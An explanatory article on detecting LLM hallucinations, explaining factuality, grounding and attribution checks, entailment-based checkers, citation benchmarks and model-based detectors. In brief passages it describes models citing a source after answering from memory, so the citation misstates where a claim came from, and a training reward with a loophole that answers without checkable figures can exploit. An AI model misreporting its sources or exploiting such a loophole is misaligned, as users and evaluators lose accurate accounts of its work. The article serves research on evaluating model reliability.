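# Hallucination detection, factuality benchmarks and the checking of AI answers against sources

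## Truth, support and citation: three ways to check an answer

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently even when they are wrong. An answer may contain a false statement, a statement that the user's documents don't support, or a citation to a page unrelated to the sentence before it. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have developed several kinds of tool to find and count them. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Checkers are programs that test whether a source supports a claim. Model-based detectors predict errors from the model's own behaviour, such as how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated.

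These tools differ in what they measure. *Factuality* is whether claims are true, whatever source the model used. *Grounding*, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether the documents supplied to the model or retrieved for it support the claims. *Attribution* is whether the source cited for a claim supports it.

All three checks start from a *claim*, the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can judge on its own. A *source* is the text someone checks the claim against, which may be a supplied document, a retrieved passage or a cited page. A source *supports* a claim if a reader who accepts the source would have to accept the claim, whether or not the source is right.

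*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the true answer differs from the one the source supports. A user asks who holds an office today, but the passage names the previous holder. The previous holder's name is faithful to the passage but wrong, and the passage does not support the correct name. If the user asks instead who held the office according to the document, the previous holder's name is correct.

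### Five claims about Everest

Suppose a model receives two short sources. According to Source 1, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first ascent of Everest in 1953, and the mountain is 8,840 m high. The height is wrong; the official figure is 8,849 m to the nearest metre. According to Source 2, John Hunt led the expedition. The model's answer contains five claims, four of them with citations.

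| Claim | Citation | Factuality: is it true? | Grounding: does either source support it? | Attribution: does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first ascent was in 1953 | Source 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everest is 8,840 m high | Source 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hunt led the expedition | Source 1 | Yes | Yes, Source 2 | No |
| Hillary kept bees | None | Yes | No | No |
| Hillary was Australian | Source 2 | No, he was a New Zealander | No | No |
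| **Claims that pass** | | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** |

Three of the five claims pass the factuality check and three pass the grounding check, but they are not the same three. The claim about bees is true but unsupported. The stated height is false, yet it passes both grounding and attribution, so a correct citation doesn't prove that a claim is true. The claim about Hunt's leadership is true and grounded but fails attribution because the cited source doesn't mention him. Only the date of the ascent passes all three checks.

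In the table, every claim that passes attribution also passes grounding. This is always true when the model cites only the sources it was given, but not when it cites from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires citations even with web search switched off, so a claim can pass attribution by citing a real page that supports it, yet fail grounding because nobody supplied that page. In general, then, none of the three checks implies another.

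Attributing a claim to a source can also change the verdict. "Everest is 8,840 m high" is false, but "Source 1 gives the height as 8,840 m" is true. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines this problem in teams of AI agents, where one agent may report another's mistake. A judge that compares the content of such a report with the world flags it, even though the report is faithful to the message it describes. The paper's initial hypothesis was that these reports had contaminated one system's hallucination scores, but its re-score did not support this.

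### From an answer to a score

Many of the sources in these studies come from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the prompt before the model writes its answer. The passages give the model something to ground its answer in, but a standard RAG system needs an extra mechanism to cite particular documents, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber. The survey also covers systems that write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. A citation from such a system can show a reader where support for a claim exists, but it is not evidence of where the claim came from.

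Before checking a long answer, evaluators usually split it into claims, usually with an LLM. *TriQua* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the model to use the user's question for context but not to extract facts from it, and to extract only statements that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify. The score is then the share of claims that pass.

That share depends on how the answer is split. A splitter might divide the first Everest claim into "people have climbed Everest" and "the first ascent was in 1953". The answer would then contain six claims, four of them true, and its factuality would rise from 60% to 67% with no change in the text. *DecMetrics* (2025) raises this problem and also notes that a splitter can alter a claim, so that the extracted version is true but no longer matches what the answer stated. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore treat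 the splitting policy as part of the measurement. They do not regard scores from different policies as interchangeable, even where the verification step is much the same.

An *entailment model* can judge a claim once the splitter has isolated it. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To check support, evaluators enter the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and count the claim as unsupported if the probability of entailment falls below a threshold. Because the model uses only the premise as evidence, it can't use the Everest sources to distinguish the true claim that Hillary kept bees from the false claim that he was Australian.

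An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for grading answers. It can be instructed to grade for support, truth or agreement with a reference answer, and some judges can also search the web. This makes judges flexible, but what they measure depends on the exact wording of their instructions.

Three statistics describe how well a checker or detector does its job. Suppose a checker gives each Everest claim a support score between 0 and 1: 0.9 for the date, 0.8 for the height, 0.4 for Hunt, 0.6 for the bees and 0.1 for the nationality. The claims that really lack support are the bees and the nationality. If the user flags everything below 0.3, only the nationality falls. *Precision*, the share of flagged claims that are real errors, is then 1 of 1, and *recall*, the share of real errors that the checker flags, is 1 of 2. With the threshold at 0.7 the checker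 catches both errors but also flags Hunt, so recall rises to 2 of 2 and precision drops to 2 of 3. (Some papers also use "factual precision" for the share of an answer's claims that are correct, which is a property of the answer and not of the checker.)

*AUROC*, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. Three supported and two unsupported claims make six pairs, and the checker orders five of them correctly. Its one mistake is ranking the unsupported claim about bees above the supported claim about Hunt. Its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends on the dataset as well as the checker. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured 0.90 for an entailment model on short claims and 0.53 for the same model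 on one set of long-form answers.

Ding and his co-authors also warn that "attribution metric" can refer to several different tests. Some scores measure only whether a passage is on the right topic, or whether it is the one a sentence came from. Source 1, for example, is about Everest, so it would score well as a topical match for "Hunt led the expedition" even though it does not support that claim.

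### The "according to the source" test

Defining support as what a reader would have to accept leaves open which reader is meant and how much that reader may infer. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) tried to make the definition more precise in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, with a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

The simplest case is a sentence *s* that a reader who knows the date can understand without any surrounding conversation. The system must provide a source *P* along with the sentence. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

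Most sentences in a conversation are not complete in this way. In one of the paper's examples, a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. Taken alone, "he was 25 years old" could be about anyone. Rashkin and her co-authors therefore apply the test to what linguists call an explicature, a restatement with the same meaning that needs no earlier conversation. Here, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, but not his age. The sentence still passes because support can include inference, and his age can be worked out from the two dates.

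Human annotators apply the framework in two steps. First they see the system's output and any preceding conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the information in the output. An answer such as "the band was The Beatles" fails this step if nobody has mentioned a band. Rashkin and her co-authors found it crucial to hide the source, because readers who can see it tend to fill in the missing details of a vague sentence and judge that version instead.

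If the output is clear, annotators see the source and decide whether it fully supports *all* of the information. Misleading wording, missing context and even slight changes of detail count as failures. One unsupported part fails the whole output, so the Everest answer scores zero under this rule, whereas counting by claims gives it 2 of 5. The strict rule spares annotators some difficult decisions about where one claim ends and the next begins, but it gives an answer with one unsupported detail the same score as an answer that is entirely made up.

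Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether an answer is true. They leave the reliability of the source to a separate measure, so Everest's wrong height passes their test. In their own experiments, each output came with a single source, such as a news article or a table, so grounding and attribution could not differ. An error like the Hunt citation requires at least two sources.

The paper acknowledges that the "generic hearer" is an idealisation. In one of its examples, a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a sentence gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical version. Partly because of edge cases like this one, five annotators judged each item in the study, and the results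 follow the majority.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied programs that summarise a BBC news article in one sentence. They defined a hallucination as any part of the summary that the article does not support, and distinguished two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the article, as when one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article presented him as a candidate for the office. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the article does not contain, as when another summary placed the election in 2016, a year the article did not mention.

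The year was correct. Maynez and his co-authors call such additions *factual hallucinations*, which sounds contradictory to anyone who uses "hallucination" to mean a falsehood. The mention of Hillary's bees is a factual hallucination, while "Hillary was Australian" is an extrinsic hallucination of the ordinary, false kind. An answer that dated the first ascent to 1954 would be an intrinsic hallucination.

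Three annotators marked up summaries of 500 articles. All three agreed that between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of the four systems contained hallucinated words. They also agreed on this for 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, which served as introductions to the articles and often held details that the rest of the text lacked. The journalists' summaries were presumed factual, though not tested, yet a strict support check would reject about three quarters of them.

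When annotators checked hallucinated summaries from 2020 systems against Wikipedia and Google, they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. "Unsupported" was therefore a fair proxy for "false" in those systems, though this may not hold for models that know more. The same study gives early evidence that entailment models' scores track faithfulness more closely than factuality, with correlations to human judgements of 0.43 and 0.26 respectively.

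Later surveys narrowed "intrinsic" hallucination to mean a contradiction of the source and "extrinsic" to mean something the source can neither confirm nor refute. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, then redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and kept hallucination separate from factuality. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) mistakenly reverses that scheme in its summary, with intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and extrinsic as deviation from the input. Since even specialists mix the terms up, a reader should probably check how each paper defines them.

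### One word, several meanings

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed in a similar way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation to chatbots, where it commonly means a false statement about the world. In the paper's opening example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

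Liu and her co-authors propose that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference for what is true and a rule for which authority takes precedence when two conflict. They define a hallucination as a claim that is false under that reference and rule. This makes hidden assumptions visible, but it doesn't settle the Holmes case until someone chooses the reference, which is what the two researchers disagree about.

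Other authors draw the line elsewhere:

- Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include both failures: fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that lacks support from external evidence.
- Fan and colleagues define hallucination by grounding alone. Their sense of grounding is wide, since it accepts support from what the model learned in training as well as from documents in the prompt.
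- Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors stated with confidence. On their view a model that replies "I don't know" has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated.

Kim and her co-authors also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% of the papers define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

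The choice of definition greatly affects results. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally define two common criteria. Let *R* be the short reference answer that a benchmark supplies with each question. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that *R* does not support. Under the truth criterion, it is a hallucination if *R* contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific, checkable claim is false. Both criteria accept a correct answer with nothing added and reject a wrong one, but only the support criterion rejects a correct answer with a true extra detail.

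In one study, people judged whether 900 answers from three small models were true, and their labels were compared with automatic ones. A strict entailment check wrongly flagged 175 of the 300 answers from one model and missed 3 real errors. The results from LLM judges varied with the prompt. On another model's 300 answers, GPT-5.4 raised 144 false alarms when the prompt described support and 40 when it described truth, though its misses rose from 0 to 17. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, going from 28 false alarms to 24, so two strong judges had applied the same instruction about support quite differently. These false alarms and misses are errors only if the goal is to measure truth. For a summary of a contract, the strict reading may be the right one.

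Some researchers avoid the single label by sorting claims into more than two bins. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a "brief", a compact set of computed facts about a neighbourhood, and had them answer questions about the place. Perez sorts each claim by where it came from and by whether it is correct:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
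| **From the brief** | Brief-true: a correct use of the brief | Brief-false: a misreading of the brief |
| **From outside the brief** | Recall: correct or defensible outside knowledge | Hallucination: false, invented or unverifiable content, or content that contradicts the brief |

In an invented passage about central Paris, "8,440 residents" is brief-true because it restates a figure in the brief. "Over 90 restaurants" is brief-false because the brief lists 79. The name of the district, the Marais, is recall because it is correct but not in the brief. A remark about three metro stations is a hallucination because the brief doesn't mention transport and the number has no support. The restaurant and metro claims are both wrong, but fixing the restaurant claim requires a model that reads the brief more carefully, while fixing the metro claim requires one that adds less to it. An LLM judge and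 a human annotator chose the same category for 85% of 2,203 claims.

In the Everest example, the sorting labels the claim about bees as recall and the claim that Hillary was Australian as hallucination, a distinction that a grounding check cannot make. It counts the 8,840 m height as a correct use of the source. Perez checks claims drawn from the brief against the brief and treats the brief as correct in any conflict, so an error in the brief itself goes unnoticed.

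## Experiments with checkers that compare an answer with a source

One checker can serve several purposes. It can find hallucinations in a summary by comparing it with the original news article, or evaluate attribution by comparing a sentence with the page it cites. It can also do the last step of a factuality check if a search program supplies the source. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reviews 74 methods and describes a common pipeline that collects evidence and then compares the output with it. Whether the result measures grounding or truth depends mostly on the evidence. Researchers on hallucination and attribution therefore share datasets and, in one important case, an entailment model.

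### Matching sentences with an entailment model

The simplest way to use an entailment model is to enter the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts at this reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed a mismatch of length. Entailment models learn mainly from pairs of single sentences, while a news article may have fifty. Their method has four steps:

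1. Split the article and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair, with the article's sentence as the premise and the summary's sentence as the hypothesis.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability of entailment, which is its best match in the article.
4. Average the best matches.

In the paper's example, the three sentences of a summary have best-match scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The third sentence is unsupported, and its low score lowers the average to 0.67. When the same model received the full source and the full summary together, it gave the summary a score of 0.91 and missed the error.

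Averaging can still hide a mistake. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.98 and one invented sentence scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Using the lowest score instead would reveal the invented sentence, but a good summary would then score badly if the entailment model wrongly gave just one of its sentences a low score. Laban and colleagues also built a version with a small trained layer that scores each sentence using all of its matches, instead of only the best match as in step 3.

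The measure for both versions was *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of supported items that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, even on a dataset where nearly every summary has the same label. Across six datasets, the simple version scored 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method.

Splitting both texts into sentences helps some entailment models more than others. With a model trained on one standard set of sentence pairs, splitting raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on pairs from Wikipedia revisions, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting. The better training data had apparently removed much of the original problem.

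*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such methods work beyond summaries. It pooled 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing, and converted each label to a yes or no on whether the source supports the whole text. The paper links this strict rule to the "according to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues. Averaged over nine of the datasets, a large entailment model had an AUROC of 0.815 and SummaC's simple version 0.814. A third method, which turns details of the answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers, reached 0.807. Counting shared words reached 0.638. Averaging the scores of the first three methods raised the AUROC to 0.860, so their mistakes differ enough to offset one another.

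Honovich and colleagues reread 80 examples where all three methods disagreed with the human label and judged the label mistaken in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. The methods' real errors were often subtle. In one example, the source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the answer called it a French word, and all three methods missed the error.

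### Scoring citations with the same model

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, took an entailment model from the TRUE project and used it to judge citations. Their benchmark, ALCE, requires a system to find 100-word passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each sentence. It has two citation scores:

- **Citation recall.** A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
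- **Citation precision.** A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the sentence's other citations entail it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

These scores describe an answer, unlike the precision and recall of a checker.

Suppose each of the five Everest claims is a sentence. Only the date and the height pass the attribution check, so citation recall is 2/5. The answer has four citations, and only those for the date and the height score 1, so citation precision is 2/4. If the model had cited both sources for Hunt, recall would rise to 3/5, because Source 2 supports the claim. Source 1 would count as irrelevant there, and precision would be 3/5.

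The precision rule handles partial support badly. For example, a sentence might give both the date of the ascent and the name of the expedition's leader. If it cites Sources 1 and 2, which each support half of it, and a third passage that supports all of it, Sources 1 and 2 count as irrelevant under the rule. The human annotators in the study, however, could give credit for partial support. The automatic scores agreed with the annotators' labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Changing the rule can also change precision substantially. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one GPT-3.5 system has a citation precision of 40% under ALCE's rule and 72% under a revised one, while its recall hardly changes (24% and 26%).

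Average scores from ALCE and from people were close, but the automatic score overstated the improvement when a system used it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised the automatic score from 75.3% to 83.9%, while the human score rose about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%. On a second set, the automatic score rose 10 points and the human score rose 9.

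### Whether the model used the source it cites

Like the "according to the source" test, citation scores don't measure whether the source is right. They don't measure its quality either, so a forum post that entails the sentence counts as much as an encyclopedia article. An answer can also have better citations but cover much less of what it should. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected points, with a citation recall of 15.5%, when it answered closed-book and a search program added citations afterwards. With passages in the prompt, it covered 12.0% of the points, but its citation recall was 51.1%.

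The scores also don't measure where a statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish *citation correctness*, which is whether the cited document supports the statement, from *citation faithfulness*, which is whether the model relied on that document. (This differs from the use of "faithfulness" to mean grounding.) A model may have learned in training that the first ascent was in 1953, write the sentence without using Source 1, and then cite Source 1 because it fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

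ALCE's closed-book system is an extreme case because the model wrote its answers without any passages. Even so, 26.7% of its sentences had full citation recall on a set of ambiguous factual questions.

A reader can still verify a sentence with a post-rationalised citation, which a model adds by answering from memory and then looking for a matching source. But if someone corrects the height in Source 1, a model that relies on the source will give the new figure, while a model that answers from memory may not.

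An LLM judge may also rely on what it already knows instead of the sources. For example, it may know that Hillary kept bees and accept that claim although neither source mentions it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests for this by removing evidence from what the judge is given. If the judge still accepts a claim after the supporting evidence is removed, its verdict didn't depend on the source.

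### Teaching a small model to check

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the model. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) aimed to train a much smaller model for the job. Ordinary entailment datasets lack the difficult cases, in which a claim contains several facts and each fact depends on several sentences in the source. Labelling enough real errors by hand would cost too much, so they had GPT-4 generate the cases in two ways.

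One way to make training examples starts from a claim written by a person. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact "the expedition included a beekeeper", they might be "Hillary was a member of the expedition" and "Hillary kept bees". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, which gives a supported example. To get an unsupported one, it writes the document again with one of the sentences left out. The two documents look nearly the same, so a model can't learn to separate them by topic or vocabulary. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining text doesn't still support the fact.

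The other way starts from a real document, which makes the text more natural. Tang and colleagues cut the document into three chunks and have GPT-4 summarise each in a sentence. They then delete each chunk's sentences one at a time and relabel each fact in the summary by whether the shortened chunk still supports it. They also pair each summary with the document's other chunks, which may support it only indirectly.

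Tang and colleagues combined the 14,000 examples produced by the two methods with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, and trained a model with 770 million parameters on the mixture. Its balanced accuracy on their benchmark was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. A model of the same design, trained on the entire entailment dataset without the manufactured examples, scored 61.4%. The 13-point difference suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number, since the weaker model was trained on over four times as many.

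### One benchmark for hallucination and attribution

The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, pools datasets from both lines of research. The datasets include news and meeting summaries, sentences from AI search engines, closed-book answers paired with evidence found later, and Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. Every item has one or more documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. Claims that the documents contradict and claims that they don't address are both labelled "unsupported". The original benchmark had ten datasets, and the maintainers' page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists eleven.

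The overall score is the average of balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. RAGTruth, the newest, has 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims but counts the same as a dataset of 358. One set of news summaries has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises a checker's overall score by about 0.08 points, which is more than the gap between the best two scores in November 2026.

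The *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows where in an answer the hallucinations are. Six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 prompts, and annotators marked the exact words that the supplied text did not support. In one example, the best time for ultrasound pictures was 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy in the source but 20 to 32 weeks in the model's answer, which the annotators classed as an evident conflict. They also had categories for subtle conflicts and for evident or subtle additions with no basis in the source. Additions count as hallucinations even when they are true, but these have a separate mark so that researchers can exclude them. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked passages, so locating an error was harder than noticing one.

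Hallucination rates varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Responses with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions from three passages | 29.1% |
| Describing a business from structured data and reviews | 68.6% |
| Summarising older news articles | 30.9% |
| Summarising recent news articles | 27.6% |
| **All tasks** | **43.1%** |

The business descriptions contained errors from misread data fields. Some models took an empty field to mean "no" and wrote, for example, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when that field was blank. The hallucination rates also combine results from very different models. About 14% of responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained a hallucination, compared with 66% of those from Mistral 7B. These rates are for models from 2023, but researchers still use the dataset to test detectors, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for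 Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

Niu and colleagues then compared ways of finding the errors. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on part of RAGTruth, had an F1 of 78.7% for detecting responses that contained a hallucination. GPT-4-turbo, given only instructions, had an F1 of 63.4%. It caught 97.9% of the faulty responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged had no hallucination. The trained model was also better at marking the exact words that were hallucinated, with an F1 of 52.7% compared with 28.3% for GPT-4-turbo.

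The trained model's lead may come partly from familiarity with the annotators' conventions, since its training and test examples had the same kinds of label. It also missed 45% of the faulty summaries. Even so, when Niu and colleagues used it to choose between responses from two weaker models, accepting only those with no detected errors, the hallucination rate fell from 52.4% to 19.3%. For 122 of the 450 prompts, neither response qualified.

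### The checkers of 2025 and 2026

Small models trained as checkers have scored about as well as large general models. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck at 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model to write a few lines of reasoning before it answers yes or no. Several companies also released "decision models" in 2026, which answer a question of a fixed type with a probability and do not generate text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on the public leaderboard in November 2026, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%.

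Progress has been slow given how much the underlying models have improved. On the ten original datasets, the leading decision model averages 78.4%, three points above GPT-4 in 2024. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, it scores 60.4%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4. Scores may be limited partly by mistaken or debatable labels, like those Honovich and colleagues found among the hardest cases in TRUE.

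Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, scored 79.51%. It splits a claim into parts and puts each part to more than one model. Two decision models read every claim, and a general-purpose LLM joins in unless both are confident that the source supports it. A contradiction counts only if two models agree on it. The system's 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so it can't be separated from the best published score of 79.45%. More informative is their comparison of the system with its three component models, on a sample of 2,992 claims:

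| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore, combining all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Decision model A and the general-purpose LLM are within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, but the LLM flags many more claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, then at these rates model A would catch 68 of them and wrongly flag 95 supported claims, while the LLM would catch 80 and wrongly flag 183. Catching 12 more errors may be worth 88 more false alarms for a drug label, but probably not for a newsletter.

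Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, address a different weakness. A judge that sees the answer while it reads the source may be inclined to confirm what the answer says. MARCH hides the answer, and divides the work among three roles played by one language model:

1. The Solver answers the user's question from the retrieved documents.
2. The Proposer turns the answer into short questions, each with the reply that the Solver's text implies.
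3. The Checker receives the questions and the documents, but neither the Solver's answer nor the implied replies, and answers the questions afresh.

If the Solver wrote that Everest is 8,804 m high, the Proposer would generate a question about the height, and the Checker would answer 8,840 m from Source 1. The difference between the two figures would reveal the Solver's error. The method focuses on such figures because models often miscopy them.

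MARCH trains a model rather than checking finished answers. The reward is 0 if every reply matches and −1 if any does not, and training adjusts the model in both its Solver and Checker roles. This all-or-nothing rule averaged 61.3% across seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the errors. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay within a supplied document, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 57.1% to 85.2%.

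The gains are large, but their size is uncertain. Li and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average score on the evaluation benchmarks themselves, which favours lucky results. They also give two different starting scores, 48.67% and 28.67%, for the untrained model on RAGTruth's data-to-text task. Their main ablations vary the reward and which roles are trained, but don't include a Checker that can see the answer, so they don't show how much hiding the answer from the Checker contributes. The reward also has a loophole, because an answer with no checkable figures can't be penalised.

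### Where checkers still fail

MiniCheck compares a claim with each document separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it, so it can miss support that is spread across documents. For example, if one source describes Hillary's ascent and another names Hunt as the expedition's leader, neither alone supports the claim "The expedition that put Hillary on the summit was led by Hunt". SummaC has the same problem within a single document when a summary sentence merges two of the article's sentences. ALCE avoids it by joining the cited passages before checking them. MiniCheck could do the same, but Tang and colleagues found this unnecessary for the datasets in their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker can combine documents.

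**Long sources.** In TRUE, the three best methods all became less accurate once the source passed about 200 words. The problem persists in 2026. Decision model A's balanced accuracy is 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more, though the two groups draw on different mixes of datasets. Checkers do worst when the source is a long article and the answer is a summary of several sentences with one wrong detail. Of the 57 unsupported summaries of this kind in LLM-AggreFact, model A caught 21 and GauntletScore caught 33.

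Much of that improvement came from checking the summary one sentence at a time. In MiniCheck, splitting claims into facts multiplied the cost by two to four and changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points, but most of those claims were single sentences, which a good model can check whole. Splitting also makes a checker stricter. When checking Wikipedia sentences against their cited pages, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, while model A accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, GauntletScore had often rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

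**Arithmetic.** A source may support a number it doesn't contain if the number can be calculated from it, as with George Harrison's age or the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films. A checker that looks for the same figure in the source will reject both. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the benchmark run, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson do not say how many of the 107 involved a calculation. Financial text, which is full of figures, is also hard for general checkers. *FISCAL* (2025) reports 38.6% recall for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on a set of financial claims, and 47.4% after training on synthetic financial examples.

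Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove context that a checker needs. If a claim reads only "he was Australian", the checker has to infer who "he" is, and the Everest sources name three men. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such claims so that they made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3% and MiniCheck's fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The rewriting probably did not help because the benchmark already pairs each claim with a document on the right subject, which makes the missing context easy to infer. A system that must first search for a source has no such document to rely on, and a search for "he was Australian" could return a page about almost anyone.

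## Experiments with detectors that examine the model instead of a source

Sometimes there is no source to check an answer against, or finding one takes too long. Model-based detectors instead look for signs of error in the model that wrote the answer, such as varying answers to the same question, low probabilities for the words it chose, or patterns in the numbers it computes while writing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these detectors by the access they need: the text alone, the text and word probabilities, or the model's internal state. Companies that offer a model only over the internet usually hide its internal state, so outsiders can't use detectors that need it.

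### Comparing repeated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" is very likely. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. A model that picks one of them at random will probably be wrong, and will probably pick a different one next time.

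SelfCheckGPT measures this variation using only the model's text output. The model writes its main answer with randomness turned off, then answers the same prompt 20 more times with randomness on. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples, and the average disagreement is the sentence's score.

Manakul and his co-authors tried five ways of making the comparison, from counting words to using an entailment model or an LLM judge. The LLM judge gives each sample a 0 if it supports the sentence and a 1 if it doesn't, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples support scores 0.25. This method penalises true details that the samples leave out. Most short biographies of Hillary don't mention that he kept bees, so the judge would probably flag that claim. The entailment version weighs contradiction against entailment and ignores the neutral verdict, so an omission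 need not count against a claim.

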